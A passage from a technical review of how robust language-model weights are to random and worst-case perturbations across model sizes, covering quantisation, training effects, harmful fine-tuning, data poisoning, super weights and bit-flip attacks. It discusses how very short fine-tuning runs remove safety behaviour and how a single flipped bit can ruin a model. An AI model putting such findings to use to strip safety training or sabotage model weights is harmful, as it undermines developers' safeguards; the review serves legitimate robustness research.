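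*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, November 2026) offers a mechanism, based on how fine-tuning changes the vectors that pass between a model's layers. Across 18 language models, most of the change was the same for every input. Adding one learned constant vector per layer gave an average accuracy of 0.746 on 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for a standard fine-tuning method and 0.620 for the original models. Even an untrained update with random weights changed the vectors in similar directions for different inputs, with an average cosine of 0.84 between each input's change and the shared part.

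If a random weight change acts largely as a constant push, the same for every input, and such a push is enough to bring out an ability the model already has, then some random changes should help. On this account, Gröger and colleagues would expect a constant push to be able to bring out more abilities in a more capable model. But a constant push can also worsen the output for every input at once, as the steepest direction does in the theory of random networks.

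### Rounding the weights

Quantisation, the rounding of a finished model's weights, is another largely undirected change. A weight stored in 4 bits can take 16 values, in 3 bits 8, and in 2 bits 4. If the values are evenly spaced and cover three standard deviations of the weights on either side of zero, the rounding error is about 12% as long as the weight vector at 4 bits, 25% at 3 bits and 58% at 2 bits.

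*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains after rounding, averaged over commonsense, knowledge and reasoning tests. The table gives the paper's results for the Qwen3 family.

| Parameters | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
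| 4 billion | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

The larger models do better at 4 and 3 bits, but all of them collapse at 2 bits. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which 3-bit rounding cut the average accuracy of Llama-3.1 from 73.7 to 59.2 at 8 billion parameters, but only from 79.0 to 77.0 at 70 billion.

These figures come from GPTQ, which uses sample text to choose roundings that disturb each layer's output as little as possible, so its errors aren't truly random. Rounding each weight to the nearest value produces errors closer to random noise, and the trend is the same. When rounded this way to 3 bits, Qwen3 keeps 37.9% of its accuracy at 8 billion parameters and 64.0% at 14 billion, while Llama-2 keeps 60.0% at 7 billion and 75.7% at 13 billion.

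Plain rounding also gives a rough check on the Gaussian experiment. If the weights of Qwen2.5-7B have the usual initial size for a layer of its width, about 0.017, then noise of σ = 0.003 is about 18% of a typical weight, which is between the rounding errors at 4 and 3 bits. Under plain rounding, the model keeps 94.2% of its accuracy at 4 bits and 40.0% at 3 bits, so accuracy collapses at roughly the same perturbation length, relative to the weights, for both rounding and Gaussian noise.

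Part of the advantage of size comes from how errors travel through the layers. Zhou and colleagues measured the error energy as a fraction of the signal energy, and found that it closely follows

error after a layer ≈ G × error before it + new error

where G is the layer's gain. In the middle layers of the smaller Qwen3 models, G stays above 1, so the error keeps growing. In the larger models these layers mostly pass the error on unchanged or shrink it slightly. Small differences in gain add up: if each of 30 layers adds a new error of 1%, the total is 30% when G is 1 and 164% when G is 1.1. The larger models also tend to introduce less error in each layer.

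More careful rounding can go below 2 bits. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that leaves each weight only three possible values and tests it on models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. It reports that smaller models are more sensitive here too, and that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive than ordinary ones with a similar number of parameters. Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, so their total parameter counts probably overstate how well they withstand rounding.

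### Training matters as well as size

Models of nearly the same size can lose very different amounts of accuracy when their weights are rounded. After plain rounding to 3 bits, Llama-2-7B keeps 60.0% of its accuracy, while the newer and slightly larger Llama-3-8B keeps 39.3%. Llama-3-8B was also trained on more text, 15 trillion tokens compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama-2-7B, according to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025).

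To test the effect of training length, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the size of the initial weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by steadily more as the number of training tokens grew. Longer training kept improving the models without noise, but past some point it made the noisy models worse.

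They explain this with a two-layer linear network of width n, which learns the features of its task one after another, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s removes an error of s², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, because the weights in each layer multiply the noise in the other. With noise σ per weight, this adds 2nσ²s to the average loss. A new feature therefore lowers the noisy network's average loss only if s is greater than 2nσ². With n = 100 and σ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 1 removes an error of 1 and adds 0.5, whereas a feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15.

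This complicates the comparison between sizes. If all six Qwen2.5 models were trained on about the same amount of text, the smallest had 64 times as many training tokens per parameter as the largest. Long training relative to its size could then partly explain why it lacks a basin. Springer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Pre-training beyond 2.5 trillion tokens made the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model worse after fine-tuning, but the researchers found no such effect in the 7-billion-parameter version up to 3 trillion tokens.

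Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) put more emphasis on the learning rate. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, they rounded the weights in hundreds of saved checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the rounding error stayed nearly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Their own 160-million-parameter models, trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens, had similar rounding errors once the learning rate had decayed. Higher learning rates gave smaller errors, sometimes without reducing quality. Averaging the weights from several points in training also gave smaller errors.

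Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern with Gaussian noise. They measured how far noise moves a model's predicted probabilities. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate fell. In theory, this is expected, because a lower learning rate lets training settle in more steeply curved regions. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

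The learning rate may not explain all of the growth in sensitivity. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their controlled runs, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reply that the shape of the schedule matters too. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, rounding errors grew more slowly with training length in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. Chen et al. report that the basin of their 127-million-parameter model widened during training. They cite Springer and colleagues but don't discuss the apparent conflict.

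Training can also target robustness to noise. Chen et al. trained a second 127-million-parameter model while adding fresh noise of σ = 0.01 to its weights at every step. When they tested both models with noise of σ = 0.035, the ordinary model's loss rose from 3.05 to 7.41, while the noise-trained model's rose only from 3.11 to 3.52. The two have the same number of parameters, so a wide basin doesn't require a large model.

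### From random to worst-case robustness

Within a model family, then, larger models usually withstand larger random changes to their weights. This doesn't imply that they also withstand larger changes chosen to do the most damage, as a simple example shows. Suppose models A and B are each at a minimum of the loss, with one steep direction among a billion flat ones. B's flat directions are half as curved as A's, but its steep direction is a hundred times as curved.

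| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature of the steep direction | 100 | 10,000 |
| Curvature of each flat direction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average rise in loss, random step of length 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 |
| Largest rise in loss, step of length 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Model B is twice as robust as model A on the random test, but its worst case is a hundred times as bad. The steep direction has little effect on the random test. In model A, the curvature along that direction would have to rise from 100 to about a billion to double the average damage from random noise.

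Chen et al. used 100,000 samples to estimate what share of random directions are harmless. Such a test can show that the harmful share is small, but even with that many samples, none is at all likely to line up with a single steep direction.

Near a minimum, the effect of random noise gives an upper bound on the worst-case curvature. Noise with standard deviation σ per weight raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the sum of all the curvatures, and because none of them is negative there, the largest can't exceed the sum. If a larger model tolerates twice the noise for the same rise in loss, its bound is a quarter as high. But the bound is very loose. In the example, it falls from a billion to 500 million while the largest curvature rises from 100 to 10,000. Away from a minimum, negative curvatures can cancel positive ones, so the sum may no longer be an upper bound.

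Real networks can behave in both ways. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model, the top curvature rose early on while the learning rate was constant, but the other large curvatures they tracked stayed low. When the learning rate fell, all of them rose together. Noise would have indicated the curvature of the steepest direction fairly well in the second phase but not in the first. Rofin and colleagues checked that their noise measure reflects top curvature, but only in a model with 14 million parameters, where a single steep direction affects the average far more than it would in a model with billions.

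Chen et al. measured tolerance to noise at six sizes of Qwen2.5, but they searched for worst-case directions only in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the worst-case direction becomes steeper or less steep as the basin widens.

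## What happens along directions chosen to do harm

Chen et al. used gradient ascent on the loss to search for the worst direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They matched the perturbation's length to that of Gaussian noise. Then they moved each model's weights along that direction and ran the same four tests as for random directions.

At the smallest step plotted, every score had already fallen as far as it could, so the curves overlap. These models' scores drop sharply in at least one direction, although almost all random steps of the same length are safe. This confirms the first premise of the argument about scale, that a harmful direction exists.

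### A cliff without a measured edge

The experiment doesn't show how far the weights can move in a harmful direction before the model fails. If the smallest step was the same as in the random experiment (σ = 0.0005), its length in Qwen2.5-7B was about 42, or roughly 3% of the length of the weights. A model that fails after moving 0.1 and a model that fails after moving 40 would then give identical curves. The scale is also uncertain, because the equation for the search sets the length of δ to √d, but in the description of the procedure each step rescales it to 1, which is about 84,000 times shorter for Qwen2.5-7B.

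A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers. Gradient ascent therefore has to use a smoother measure, and the direction it finds may not be the one that lowers the benchmark score most.

This experiment doesn't test the claim about scale because its three models are about the same size. To rank models by fragility, researchers would have to shrink the step until the scores recover. They would have to do this for several model sizes from one family, with an equally thorough search at each size.

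### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Fine-tuning gives a better idea of the distances involved. Chen et al. measured how far several kinds of further training moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and compared these distances with the length of random noise that the model largely tolerates, which is about 251.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length | Share of tolerated noise length |
| --- | --- | --- |
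| To the official version for long documents | 152 | 61% |
| Back to the base model, before instruction training | 26 | 10% |
| Training on ordinary instructions, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| Training on ordinary instructions, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Brief training on harmful examples | 0.071 | 0.03% |

The harmful run moved the weights the least and still removed the model's safety behaviour. Random noise of the same length would change a typical weight by less than a millionth. The model tolerates random noise about 3,500 times as long, so the width of the basin gives almost no information about how far an attacker has to move the weights.

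In the same run, safety collapsed quickly as Chen et al. continued along the harmful direction, but scores for mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed intact, much as they do along a random direction. A direction can therefore be close to the worst for one kind of behaviour while barely affecting the rest. This damage is narrower than their introduction suggests when it asks why adversarial fine-tuning destroys all of a model's capabilities.

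Chen et al. found a similar split with training data in which an assistant secretly writes insecure code. Earlier research had shown that training on such data can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Chen et al. moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along the gradient for the insecure examples, then along the gradient for matching examples of secure code. General knowledge held up equally far in both directions, but safety failed much sooner along the insecure-code gradient.

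These lengths are a poor measure of fragility because they depend on the training settings. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 3.3 made the run on ordinary instructions move the weights almost 13 times as far. The length of the harmful run is also only an upper limit on the shortest harmful change, since a better-chosen direction might remove safety sooner. The distance back to the base model is another upper limit, because a step of 26 in that direction undoes all the instruction training. Developers often publish both the base and instruction-trained models at several sizes, so researchers could compare this distance across a model family.

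Even in a small model, a short step along a training direction can do far more damage than a long random one. Chen et al. also fine-tuned their 127-million-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. By the time the weights had moved a distance of about 1.1, the loss on the original training text had risen from 3.05 to 4.90. A random step a hundred times as long raised it only to 3.13.

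The damage also depended heavily on the training method. The same distance of fine-tuning raised the loss from 3.08 to only 3.26 for a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which repeatedly takes a short step up the gradient and then lowers the loss at the point it reaches. For the version trained with random noise in its weights, the loss rose from 3.11 to 3.37. The damage differed by a factor of ten across the three models, which all have the same number of parameters.

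### What the smoothing guarantee covers

The guarantee that Chen et al. derive from the basin holds in every direction, including the worst one. The smoothed model's score, p(θ), is its average benchmark score over all draws of the noise in its weights.

The noisy weights form a cloud centred on θ, with a spread of σ in each direction. Fine-tuning moves the centre by a distance r. If r is much smaller than σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the average score cannot change much.

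The proof asks how the failures would have to lie for such a move to do the most harm. The answer is that they all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. If 10% of the draws fail, this boundary is 1.28σ from the centre, because 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. A move of length r towards the boundary reduces the distance to 1.28σ − r. For any starting score, this gives

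p(θ + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Take σ = 0.003, a starting score of 0.9 and a change of length 0.0015. Then r/σ is 0.5, and Φ(1.28 − 0.5) is 0.78, so the smoothed model keeps a score of at least 0.78. At a length of 0.003 the guaranteed score is 0.61, and at 0.01 it is only 0.02.

Chen et al. list 0.01 as the size of the guaranteed region for Qwen2.5-7B. With σ = 0.003, a guaranteed score of 0.5 at that distance requires a starting score of 99.96%. The harmful run went seven times as far, to 0.071. To extend the guarantee that far, the smoothed model would have to fail on fewer than one draw in 10¹²³.

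The length of the noise grows with d and the guaranteed length doesn't, so the gap between them is wider in larger models. The next table shows how much wider, for a starting score of 0.9. It assumes that the 32-billion-parameter model's basin is exactly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's, and that a trillion-parameter model's basin is no wider than the 32-billion-parameter model's.

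| Parameters | Tolerated noise σ | Length with a guaranteed score of 0.5 | Length of the noise | Noise length divided by guaranteed length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 0.003 | 0.0038 | 251 | 65,000 |
| 32 billion | 0.006 | 0.0077 | 1,073 | 140,000 |
| 1 trillion (hypothetical) | 0.006 | 0.0077 | 6,000 | 780,000 |

At lengths within this gap, random noise is harmless, but the theorem doesn't rule out harm from other perturbations. It doesn't show that such harm occurs either, because it gives only a lower bound. The worst arrangement the mathematics permits is a flat boundary with every failure on one side, but a real model's failures may be scattered in many directions.

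In an appendix, Chen et al. infer from the wider basins that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning and jailbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that worst-case directions may be far more harmful in larger models. The theorem supports neither claim, because two models with the same guarantee can have very different true worst cases.

The guarantee also does not cover a model that runs without added noise, as deployed models normally do. Such a model could fail at its exact weights even if almost all the neighbouring settings work, since a small region of failures barely lowers the average. Chen et al. say that a single noisy draw performs about as well as the average in practice. Their theoretical argument for this assumes a limit on how fast the benchmark score changes with the weights, but a score that counts right and wrong answers changes in jumps, so it has no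 such limit.

### Why wide networks can learn with small changes

Chen et al. also expect larger models to be stable because of lazy training, in which each weight of a wide neural-tangent network moves very little as the network learns. They infer that a large enough model will stay close to its starting point during fine-tuning and so keep its old abilities.

The calculation starts from the output f for one example. For a small weight change δ,

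f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + g·δ

where g is now the gradient of the output rather than of the loss. The shortest δ that changes the output by an amount y points along g and has length |y|/‖g‖. For several examples at once, the length is at most ‖y‖/s, where y lists the desired changes and s is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the gradients.

Both formulas apply whether or not y is an improvement. It could be a rise in the score of a correct answer to a new kind of question, or an equal fall in the score of a refusal. If the gradients are equally long in both cases, so is the shortest weight change. A network that can learn a useful task with a relatively small weight change can therefore learn a harmful one with a similarly small change. The theory that Chen et al. cite for reassurance thus also supports their worry about worst-case directions.

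How much support it gives depends on the budget and the parametrisation. The table below assumes that the weights are stored at a size of around 1, that most are in square hidden layers of width n, and that models grow only in width.

| Parametrisation | Shortest change with a given effect | The same, relative to the weights | Relative length at 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
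| Neural-tangent | constant | 1/n | 12 times smaller |
| Maximal-update | √n | 1/√n | 3.4 times smaller |

For perturbations of fixed length, widening the network gives an attacker no advantage under either rule. (The bound Chen et al. derive for the required update doesn't contain the width, so their statement that the update goes to zero is true only of the change per weight.) For perturbations of fixed relative length, widening does help the attacker, though much less under the maximal-update rule.

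Small weight changes can still greatly alter the output of a well-trained network. Training drives the gradient of the loss towards zero, but mainly by removing errors, and the gradient of the output can stay large. The small loss gradient is therefore a weaker objection to the argument from adversarial inputs than it first appears. The lazy-training results are limited because they describe networks near their random initial weights, and a language model is far from those weights when fine-tuning begins.

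Chen et al. describe a future regime in which models can learn new tasks without any risk to old abilities. They estimate that a task of complexity k needs a radius of order √(k/d), which shrinks as the model grows, while the guaranteed radius grows with the basin, so the new task eventually fits inside the guaranteed region. A harmful task that conflicts with the old behaviour would not fit there, because the guarantee rules out the loss of that behaviour, at least in the smoothed model. They acknowledge that current models haven't fully reached this regime. In Qwen2.5-7B, even the shortest ordinary fine-tuning run moved the weights 25 times the listed guaranteed radius.

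### How simple the updates can be

Experiments on fine-tuning give some support to the idea that larger models are easier to redirect, though most of them count the numbers that training has to adjust and not the distance that the weights move. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced the d weights by a much shorter list z of k adjustable numbers:

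θ = θ₀ + P(z)

θ₀ is the pretrained model, and P is a fixed random map that spreads each of the k numbers in z over all the weights. Training changed only z. The intrinsic dimension of the task for that model is the smallest k that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

The damage from worst-case weight perturbations has been measured in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, whose large versions have about three times as many parameters as their base versions. The models were tested on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether two questions mean the same thing.

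| Model | Paraphrases | Matching questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension strongly tended to fall as parameter count rose across more than a dozen pretrained models. It also fell as pre-training went on, so parameter count isn't the only cause. They lacked the resources to train a series of models that differed only in size, so the models they compared also differ in training method. The result also depends somewhat on the map P. The figures in the table come from a version of P that can adjust how strongly each layer changes. With a simpler map, BERT-Large needed more numbers than BERT-Base for the paraphrase task (2,493 versus 1,861).

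A low intrinsic dimension means that good solutions are plentiful, but not necessarily close to the pretrained weights. If nearly every random 207-dimensional slice through those weights contains a solution, the solutions can't be isolated points in a space of hundreds of millions of dimensions. But if the outputs respond linearly, a change confined to k random dimensions out of d has to be about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest unrestricted change, by the same rule that Fawzi and colleagues derived for inputs. For RoBERTa-Large and k = 207, the factor is about 1,300. A larger model with a lower k could therefore need a shorter change, a longer one or one of the same length.

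The pattern seems to continue in much larger models. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Adjusting 13 numbers raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and adjusting 120 raised it to 95%. Larger Qwen2.5 models came within 5% of the result of full fine-tuning with fewer adjustable numbers, in absolute terms as well as relative to model size. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of parameters could learn many tasks by adjusting only a handful.

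As with intrinsic dimension, each of these numbers controls a fixed pattern of changes across many weights, so changing just 13 numbers can still move the weights a long way. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions raised accuracy only to 83%, and Llama models generally needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to perform as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge and only need to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Qwen may also have seen similar problems during pre-training.

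If that explanation is right, a harmful target could be just as simple when the model already has the relevant knowledge and only has to stop refusing. Targets that don't fit what the model has learned may behave differently. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares two Gemma-3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, as they learn from worked solutions of varying quality. With effective styles of reasoning, the larger model had the lower intrinsic dimension. But when the solutions were very short and contained several distracting statements, the larger model needed over 500 million adjustable numbers, while the smaller one needed 31 million.

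So larger models may be easier to steer towards coherent behaviour and harder to fit to noise. But the difficulty of fitting them to noise offers little protection against destructive changes, because an attacker who only wants wrong answers doesn't need the model to learn any particular pattern of them.

### Harmful fine-tuning at different sizes

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made the broadest direct comparison of harmful training across model sizes in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data that contained a small share of harmful examples. They scored the models' behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and measured harm as the increase in score.

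On the dataset meant to remove safety behaviour, larger models showed a bigger increase on average. If the regression uses natural logarithms, ten times as many parameters went with an increase about 0.15 larger after five passes through the data. The trend was weaker but still statistically significant for data that taught political bias. For data that taught models to write insecure code under certain conditions, the trend was in the same direction but not significant.

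In Google's Gemma-2 series, by contrast, larger versions learned less harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues say this might be because Google used distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. The smallest Gemma-2 model was also unusually vulnerable for its size, so the larger ones may not have been especially robust.

The study measured behaviour but not how far training moved the weights. The training settings were the same at every size, but the larger models' weights may still have moved farther. The score for harmful answers is also higher when the content is specific and convincing, so if a small and a large model both stop refusing, the large one can score higher just because it writes better answers.

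Another possible explanation, which Bowen and colleagues suggest, is that larger models learn everything from fewer examples. Canale (2026) provides some evidence for this from training in the opposite direction. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale measured the computation needed to correct unwanted behaviour in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It stayed almost constant for false answers, scaling as the parameter count to the power −0.05, and grew as the parameter count to the power 0.48 for statements of risky intentions. Because the computation per training example grows roughly in proportion to model size, larger models needed fewer examples in both cases. This advantage weakened among the larger models, and Canale could not determine the trend for two other behaviours.

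The effect of size may also depend on the kind of damage. Bowen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. After harmful training, the two larger models misclassified almost all negative reviews, while the smallest misclassified 40%. But when the aim was to ruin performance on other tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected. Three models from one series are weak evidence, but the result fits the possibility that larger models are easier to train into a specific harmful behavior without their general performance being easier to ruin.

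Other research leaves the question open. Canale's survey of how risks change with scale covers five studies of harmful fine-tuning and poisoned data, and lists only the one by Bowen and colleagues as finding a trend with model size. The other four found that safety training is fragile but reported no such trend.

### Changes in proportion to each weight

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, calculate the worst case under the kind of budget that Kwon and colleagues use, which scales each change to the size of the weight. They multiply each weight θᵢ by 1 + εᵢ and limit the length of the list of εᵢ to r. To first order, the rise in the loss depends on the product of each weight and its gradient entry:

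wᵢ = −θᵢgᵢ

This product is the weight-adjusted gradient. The largest possible rise is r‖w‖₂, which the attacker reaches by choosing the εᵢ in proportion to −wᵢ. In the two-weight toy model, the gradient at (2.1, 3.1) is (10, 0.1), so w is (−21, −0.31) and has length 21. With r = 0.01, the first-order rise is 0.21, nearly all of it from raising θ₁ by 1%.

Comparing ‖w‖₂ across several model sizes from one family would directly test the claim about scale under this budget, at least for small steps. Datta and colleagues instead used the products to rank individual weights by importance. They then set the highest-ranked weights to zero in LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

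Datta and colleagues made performance on programming, mathematics and commonsense tests collapse by setting at most two weights per million to zero. LLaMA3.2-3B scored almost nothing on most of the tests after about 1,500 weights were set to zero. With 8,000 weights set to zero, Qwen3-4B answered one arithmetic problem by repeating a name over and over. It still solved that problem when the same number of weights were chosen by size alone or by gradient alone.

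The first-order theory explains only part of this result. Setting a weight to zero means εᵢ = −1, which changes the loss by about wᵢ. Removing the weights with the most positive wᵢ should therefore raise the loss, and removing those with the most negative wᵢ should lower it. But Datta and colleagues found that the models collapsed in both cases. Removing a weight entirely is evidently too large a change for the formula to be accurate, and interactions between the removed weights may also matter.

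The three models come from three different families, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from differences in architecture and training. The budget also grows with the model, from about 6,000 weights in LLaMA3.2-3B to about 24,000 in Gemma3-12B, because it is set at two weights per million.

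## Damage from changing only a few weights or bits

Limiting how many weights or stored bits an attacker can change is the most direct way to compare small and large networks. If the change to each weight is also capped, the attacker can't make a larger overall perturbation in a larger network, but has more weights to choose from.

Having more weights to choose from adds little damage by itself. If the gradient entries, which set the first-order damage, followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 6.0 times the typical entry among half a billion and about 6.8 times among 70 billion. If typical entries were the same size in both models, changing one chosen weight would then do only about an eighth more damage in the larger model. But trained networks contain far more extreme weights than a bell curve would produce, so experiments are needed to answer the question.

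All the counts of chosen changes below are upper limits, because a better search might ruin the same model with fewer.

### How far one flipped bit moves a weight

Flipping one bit is the smallest possible change when measured by the number of bits changed, but it can be enormous when measured by length, meaning how far the weights move. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its order of magnitude, and further bits that set its digits. An 8-bit integer format instead gives each weight one of 256 evenly spaced values. The table shows how flipping one bit changes a weight of 0.15625, an example from *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019). The last row assumes that the largest weight in the layer is 1.

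| Flipped bit | New value | Length of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A minor digit, 32-bit floating point | 0.156258 | 0.000008 |
| Sign, 32-bit floating point | −0.15625 | 0.31 |
| Highest exponent bit, 32-bit floating point | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁷ |
| Highest bit, 8-bit integer | −0.85 | 1.0 |

The exponent flip is about 10³⁵ times as large as the random noise that Qwen2.5-7B largely tolerates, so damage from it is very little evidence of how steep the loss is near the trained weights. The sign flip and the integer flip are much smaller, so damage from them is better evidence of a sensitive direction.

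### Image classifiers

Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers with 21,840 to 138 million parameters, all stored in 32-bit floating point. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could make the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. Between 40% and 99% of the parameters were vulnerable, depending on the network. Every network also had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit removed over 90% of its accuracy.

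The share of parameters that were vulnerable barely changed with size. Doubling the width of a small digit classifier raised its parameter count from 21,840 to 85,670 and the number of vulnerable parameters from 10,972 to 42,812, about half of the total in both cases. Changes to the architecture or the number format had much larger effects. Replacing ReLU with a function that lets negative values through raised the share from 50% to 99%. Capping the output of each unit lowered it from 47% to 3% in another network, and storing the weights at low precision lowered it from 50% to 1–2% in a digit classifier.

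Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, studied networks with 8-bit integer weights, where a single flip can't make a weight extremely large. They counted how many chosen flips it took to reduce ImageNet accuracy below 0.2%, which is close to guessing among its 1,000 classes. The flip counts are medians of five trials.

| Network | Weights | Flips needed | Flips per 10 million bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
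| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 13 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 million | 11 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 11 | 0.54 |
| AlexNet | 61 million | 17 | 0.35 |

AlexNet, the largest network, takes the most bit flips to ruin, but those flips are the smallest share of its bits. Rakin and colleagues point out that within the ResNet family, larger networks take slightly fewer flips. But in their own results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median rose from 10 flips for a 20-layer ResNet to 18 for a 56-layer one. By comparison, a hundred random flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by less than 1%.

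A much broader survey, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025), found no clear relation between size and damage. Flipping the signs of ten chosen weights removed over 60% of the accuracy of 43 of the 48 ImageNet classifiers tested. In five families that included networks of different sizes, most networks fell to a similar accuracy regardless of size. Even 100,000 random sign flips had no consistent effect on many of the 48 networks.

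### Removing single weights from language models

A language model with billions of parameters can lack the redundancy to survive the loss of one. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to guessing. They call such a weight a super weight. Llama-7B normally completes "my favorite condiment is" with "mustard", but with its super weight set to zero, it produces a string of unrelated symbols (Wesel, 2025, *Language Models Are Getting Harder to Kill*).

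*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the experiment on five models, using the super weights Yu and colleagues identified. The accuracy figures are for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Weights removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 1.3 billion | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
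| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The two OLMo models allow the fairest comparison of sizes, since they come from one family and lost the same number of weights. Loss rose by almost the same amount in both, 8.2 for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger one. Judged by accuracy alone, the larger model would seem much more robust, because it lost only about 27% of its margin over guessing while the smaller one lost 94%. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a badly damaged model can still rank four fixed answers correctly when it can no longer generate text.

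These perturbations change few weights and move the model only a short distance. The largest weight in OLMo-1B has a magnitude of 0.83, so removing two weights moves the model at most 1.2. Random noise of that length would change a typical weight by about 0.00003. The damage also doesn't depend on particular inputs. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in the internal signals on all 1,000 text samples.

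Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in the relevant layers of five other models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and saw no measurable harm. They conclude that super weights may not be universal. Their evidence is weak because they chose the weights by size alone, and a model's most important weight may not be its largest.

### Flipping single bits in language models

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) report in *SBFA* that flipping one chosen bit ruined each of seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 53–77% to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The changed weight always stayed within the normal range for its layer, so an extremely large weight can't explain the damage.

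They also tested 100 candidate flips per model and counted how many could each push the model below the level of guessing. The counts allow a rough comparison across the Qwen3 family, although they would probably change with a different set of candidates.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful single flips, 16-bit floating point | Harmful single flips, 8-bit integer weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 53 | 2 |
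| 4 billion | 15 | 2 |
| 8 billion | 38 | 2 |
| 14 billion | 40 | 2 |

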